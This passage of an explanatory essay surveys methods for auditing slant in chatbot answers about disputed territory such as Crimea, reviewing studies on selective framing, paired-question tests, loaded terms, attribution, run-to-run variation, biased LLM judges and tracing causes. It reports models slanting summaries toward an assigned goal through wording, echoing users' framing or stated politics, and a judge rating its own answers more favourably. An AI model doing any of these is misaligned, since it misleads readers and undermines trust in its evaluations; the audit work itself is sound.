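Giannouris and colleagues use the same imbalance formula in JANUS, their test of how an institutional goal changes a model's summary of six true facts. They also score four other features. The table shows the average change across the 12 model set-ups when the researchers replaced neutral instructions with a goal. The scales differ, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable.

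| Feature | How the researchers scored it | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse ones | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Favourable text minus adverse text, divided by the total of the two | 0.056 |
| Order | How often a favourable fact comes before an adverse one | 0.106 |
| Numbers | Share of the source's figures left out | 0.016 |
| Framing | 1 for wording that helps the goal, 0 for neutral, −1 for wording that hurts it | 0.202 |

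An auditor who only counted facts would have found almost no slant, because even models given a goal included 98.5 per cent of the adverse facts. In one example, both summaries of a health insurance plan contained all six facts, but the one meant to increase enrolment described a maximum annual cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" and the lack of ordinary cover outside the insurer's network as an "emergency safety net".

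The scores partly match human judgement. Two annotators compared the neutral and goal-driven summaries without knowing which was which. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56 per cent of the time for the 25 highest-scoring pairs, and 14 per cent of the time for the 25 lowest. They compared only these extremes, so it is less certain how well scores in the middle of the scale match human judgement.

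Selection probably matters more in a chatbot's answer about Crimea than in JANUS, where the models had only six facts to summarise and could easily include them all. A chatbot has to leave out nearly everything written about the peninsula. JANUS also measures the change from a model's own neutral answer. If state news had already slanted that answer, the slant would be in both summaries and would cancel out.

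### Asking the same question about both sides

An auditor can measure slant without writing a list of facts by asking matching questions about two states and comparing the answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for American politics in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They asked models to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject was in 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

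An LLM judge compared each pair using a catalogue of 38 techniques in seven categories. The category on selecting information has five techniques:

- presenting only the facts that support one account
- leaving out the background needed to understand an event
- dwelling on one side's successes or the other's failures
- treating an extreme example as typical
- highlighting one group's grievances over similar ones elsewhere.

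Other categories cover loaded labels, how an answer assigns blame and how it treats sources. Many of these techniques are defensible in a single answer, so the judge compared pairs of answers and looked for differences. It scored each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias, and the researchers averaged the scores into a percentage measuring even treatment. They scored helpfulness separately because a model could otherwise do well by being equally evasive about everything.

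| Model | Even treatment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The second row shows the effect of further training on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, the researchers generated a subtly left-leaning and a subtly right-leaning answer, then rewarded the model for answers that fell between the two, with no reward for unhelpful ones. For the other half, they rewarded direct, helpful replies. Instructions alone worked less well. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 its developer's published instructions on even-handedness raised its even treatment to 50.8 per cent but lowered its helpfulness to 52.4.

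The catalogue would be easier to apply to state news than the training would. A point halfway between Russia's account of the referendum and Ukraine's isn't necessarily fair, particularly if one account leaves out the soldiers. The catalogue lists false balance as a form of bias. Phan and colleagues think the method could work for politics outside the United States, but they removed regional conflicts from the training topics unless those conflicts had clear left and right sides in American politics.

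Their pairs are also uneven. Islam and Christianity have different histories, and empathy and logic aren't rivals, so two fair answers could differ a lot. *Poli-Bias* (2026) avoids this by giving a model two legally identical scenarios with the two countries' roles swapped. Its judge ignores differences in length or layout, but counts an extra hedge or a more loaded term as a small inconsistency and names the country that benefits. This isolates the effect of a country's name very well. But a model could treat Russia and Ukraine identically in such a scenario and still omit the soldiers from its account of 2014.

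Equal treatment can also be the wrong standard. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), models had to attribute a counterfactual "against" vote to one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members. An even spread would give each member 20 per cent. Three of the four models chose Russia more than half the time, and the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, chose the United States about 60 per cent of the time. But Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member since the Cold War, so a model that relied on the voting record would also choose it often.

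### Contested words

An auditor can easily list pairs of loaded terms, such as "rejoined" and "annexed", and record which one an answer uses. Deciding what count would be fair is harder. Ukrainian outlets write "annexed", but so do many foreign newspapers and reference works, so an answer that uses only that word isn't necessarily repeating Ukrainian state media. Using each word once would make the count even but might just confuse the reader.

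Li and colleagues used a method called information pursuit to look for the features that best distinguish the two countries' coverage. They had a language model write 19 yes-or-no questions about English-language articles on Crimea, such as whether the article describes Crimea as occupied or uses the word "claimed". The same model answers the questions, and a second model estimates from the answers which country's outlet published the article. At each step, the software picks the question predicted to leave the least uncertainty about the country.

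It measures uncertainty as entropy:

> H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the article is Russian. In a hypothetical example, *p* is 0.5 before any questions, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If a "yes" raised *p* to 0.95, the entropy would fall to 0.29 bits, so that answer would remove most of the uncertainty.

For 93.9 per cent of the sampled articles, the software asked whether the article describes Crimea as part of Russia. For 85.7 per cent, it asked whether the article mainly discusses diplomatic negotiations. These percentages reflect how useful the software predicted the questions would be, not how often it identified the right country.

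An auditor could apply the same questions to chatbots' answers and see whose coverage the answers resemble. This would be a good way to find answers worth reading closely, but an answer can resemble one side's coverage without being slanted. An article about negotiations can be fair even if one side's outlets publish more of them. The method also can't detect differences that its 19 questions don't cover, and none of the questions is about soldiers at the referendum.

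### Who says so

An answer can repeat both sides' claims equally often and still favour one side by how it attributes them. For example, it might state three Russian claims as fact but introduce three Ukrainian claims with "Kyiv alleges". An auditor can compare the share of each side's claims that the answer attributes, which here is none for the Russian claims and all for the Ukrainian ones. The auditor can also compare how often the answer introduces each side's claims with neutral verbs such as "said" or with verbs that imply doubt, such as "alleged".

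This measure works only for disputed claims. A chatbot has no reason to attribute the date of the referendum to anyone, and adding "according to Ukraine" to the soldiers' presence would make a well-established fact look like a partisan claim. The attribution also has to be informative. In the referendum reply, the 97 per cent is attributed to "the official count", with no indication of whose officials did the counting.

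### What a reader would conclude

Yi's scheme, RCMN, compares what readers would conclude from the whole message with what the evidence supports. Readers of the referendum reply would probably conclude that Crimeans freely chose Russia. The evidence supports something closer to "Russia held a vote after its troops had taken control, and most governments that have taken a position reject the result". The size of the gap between the two conclusions doesn't depend on whether the slant comes from omission, order or wording.

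Yi also tested whether five models could do this from the message and a short description of its context, without the fact-checkers' evidence. The models predicted the reader's conclusion well, fully matching the reference in 84 to 97 per cent of cases. They were much worse at naming the technique, where the best model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.52 across the categories on a scale where 1 is perfect.

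The models also struggled to recognise messages that weren't misleading, with scores from 0.03 to 0.39 for that category. The dataset has only 63 such messages, so these scores are imprecise. But an auditor who asked a model whether a chatbot's answer was slanted would probably get a lot of false alarms. It would be safer to have the model predict what a reader would conclude from the answer, then have people who know the evidence judge that conclusion.

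### The user's own words

A chatbot may seem slanted because it is echoing the person who asked. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten political topics, including the war in Ukraine, using pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones.

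Both figures are averages over two kinds of test:

| Format | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Written answers | 9.8% | 1.2% |

Written answers are closer to ordinary use, so their lower figures matter more to most users. The multiple-choice figure for closed models comes almost entirely from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs, while the other two switched in less than 1 per cent. The study measured which side a model took, not whether its statements were true or which facts it left out.

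Someone who asks about Crimea's "reunification" might get a different answer from someone who asks about its "annexation". An auditor should therefore ask the question with each word and with a neutral one, and report the scores separately. If a model scored 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1 on the three versions, its answers would mainly reflect the user's wording. If it scored about 0.6 on all three, the model itself would be slanted.

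The auditor shouldn't reveal any political views either. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues told models that the user was liberal or conservative, the two sets of answers differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale.

### Variation between runs

A chatbot can also give different answers when asked the same question more than once. *Echoes of Power* (2025) compared ChatGPT with DeepSeek on geopolitical questions but ran each query only once, a limitation it acknowledges. Some of the differences it found may therefore be due to chance.

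Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps distinguish slant from random variation. If the model's imbalance score has a standard deviation of 0.4 across runs, a single score of 0.6 is weak evidence of slant. The average of 16 runs would have a standard error of 0.4/√16 = 0.1, so an average of 0.6 would be hard to explain as chance. The auditor also needs many different questions, because repeating one question only makes the result for that question more precise.

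### Judges with leanings of their own

Most of these measures rely on an LLM judge to recognise a fact, a tone or a slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges on answers with a known leaning, with positive scores meaning left-leaning. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The judges agreed closely, so averaging their scores didn't bring the balanced answer to zero. The supposedly balanced answer may, however, have leaned slightly left.

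A judge may also favour its own answers. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Cohere's Command-A rated its own answers even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than two other judges did. The other two showed almost no such bias.

Phan and colleagues report that all four of their judges ranked the models in the same order, but their detailed results support this only for the model they had trained, which always came first. Among the six models from other companies that they compared this way, GPT-5.5 came first when it was the judge and fourth under each of the other three judges. The finding that training helped is therefore solid, but the order of the commercial models depends on the judge.

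*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) chose judges with different political leanings and put a definition of neutrality in their instructions. Both precautions are sensible, but the definition came from Wikipedia's policy, which may have given Wikipedia an advantage. Judges from the American left and right might also share the same view of Russia, so including both would do little to prevent bias when they assess a dispute between states.

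Human ratings are the best check, but they don't always match the judges' ratings. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between the two on 100 answers from the set on which judges disagreed most. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 on 200 answers. Even so, changing the terms reversed between 7.8 and 20.5 per cent of open-weight models' written answers, depending on the judge.

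### Who writes the list

People who disagree about a territory will also disagree about which facts belong on the list. In the ten-fact illustration, the answer omitted four facts that favour the weaker side. If someone persuaded the reviewers that three of those four were irrelevant, the imbalance would fall from 0.6 to 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.3, even though the answer stayed the same.

Giannouris and colleagues largely avoided this problem by inventing their scenarios, which a study of Crimea can't do. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) takes 109 historical events from Wikipedia and acknowledges that this may favour official histories. Its account of the Korean War, for example, uses American and British perspectives instead of Korean ones.

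*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements on ten topics, labelling each by the side it favours, not by whether it is true. The same distinction applies to a list of facts, so reviewers should first check that each item is true and then decide whether leaving it out would change a reader's conclusion. Otherwise they may include a false claim for the sake of balance.

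Auditors can't make everyone agree on a list to score answers against, but they can publish theirs before testing any models, then rescore the answers using lists from each side. If an answer favours Russia even on a list drawn up by Russian reviewers, the choice of list is unlikely to explain the result. If the result reverses when the list changes, the auditor has measured disagreement between reviewers more than slant in the chatbot.

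### Finding the cause

An imbalance of 0.6 looks the same whether it comes from training data, retrieved pages, post-training or the user's wording. It may also reflect the available evidence, if independent reporting mostly supports one side. An investigator can separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time and measuring the imbalance again.

| Change | What a large drop in the imbalance would suggest |
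|---|---|
| Turn off web search | Retrieved pages contributed |
| Rephrase the question neutrally | The model was echoing the user |
| Test the raw model, before post-training | Post-training contributed |
| Use a different judge | The original judge was biased |
| Retrain with fairer versions of the state's articles | The slant in those articles contributed |

Examining the training data can show whether it is a plausible cause of the slant before anyone pays to retrain a model. If the corpus is open, investigators could use text matching to count the documents on each topic that repeat a state's wording. They could then check whether those documents omit the same facts as the model's answers, and whether the answers are more slanted on topics where the state's wording is more common. In the referendum example, they would count how many of the documents that report the vote also mention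 the soldiers.

Such a pattern would still be only a correlation, because governments script the most news on subjects they care about, and their supporters write about those subjects too. A controlled retraining could settle the question for that model. If a model trained on the original state articles had an imbalance of 0.6 and an otherwise identical one trained on fairer versions had 0.2, the slant in the articles would account for 0.4, provided that repeated training runs varied by much less than that.

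Training can also reduce a slant without revealing its origin. The consistency training made Qwen3-14B's answers more even, but that doesn't show whether its pretraining corpus or post-training had made them uneven. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that finding the origin of the effects they measured would require comparing versions of a model saved at successive stages of training.

To investigate ChatGPT or Claude, outsiders could retrain an open model on a state's articles, record which facts disappear from its answers, and check whether the commercial chatbots leave out the same ones. A close match on unusual omissions would suggest that the state's content had influenced the chatbots, especially if the chatbots included those facts when asked in a language in which the state publishes little.
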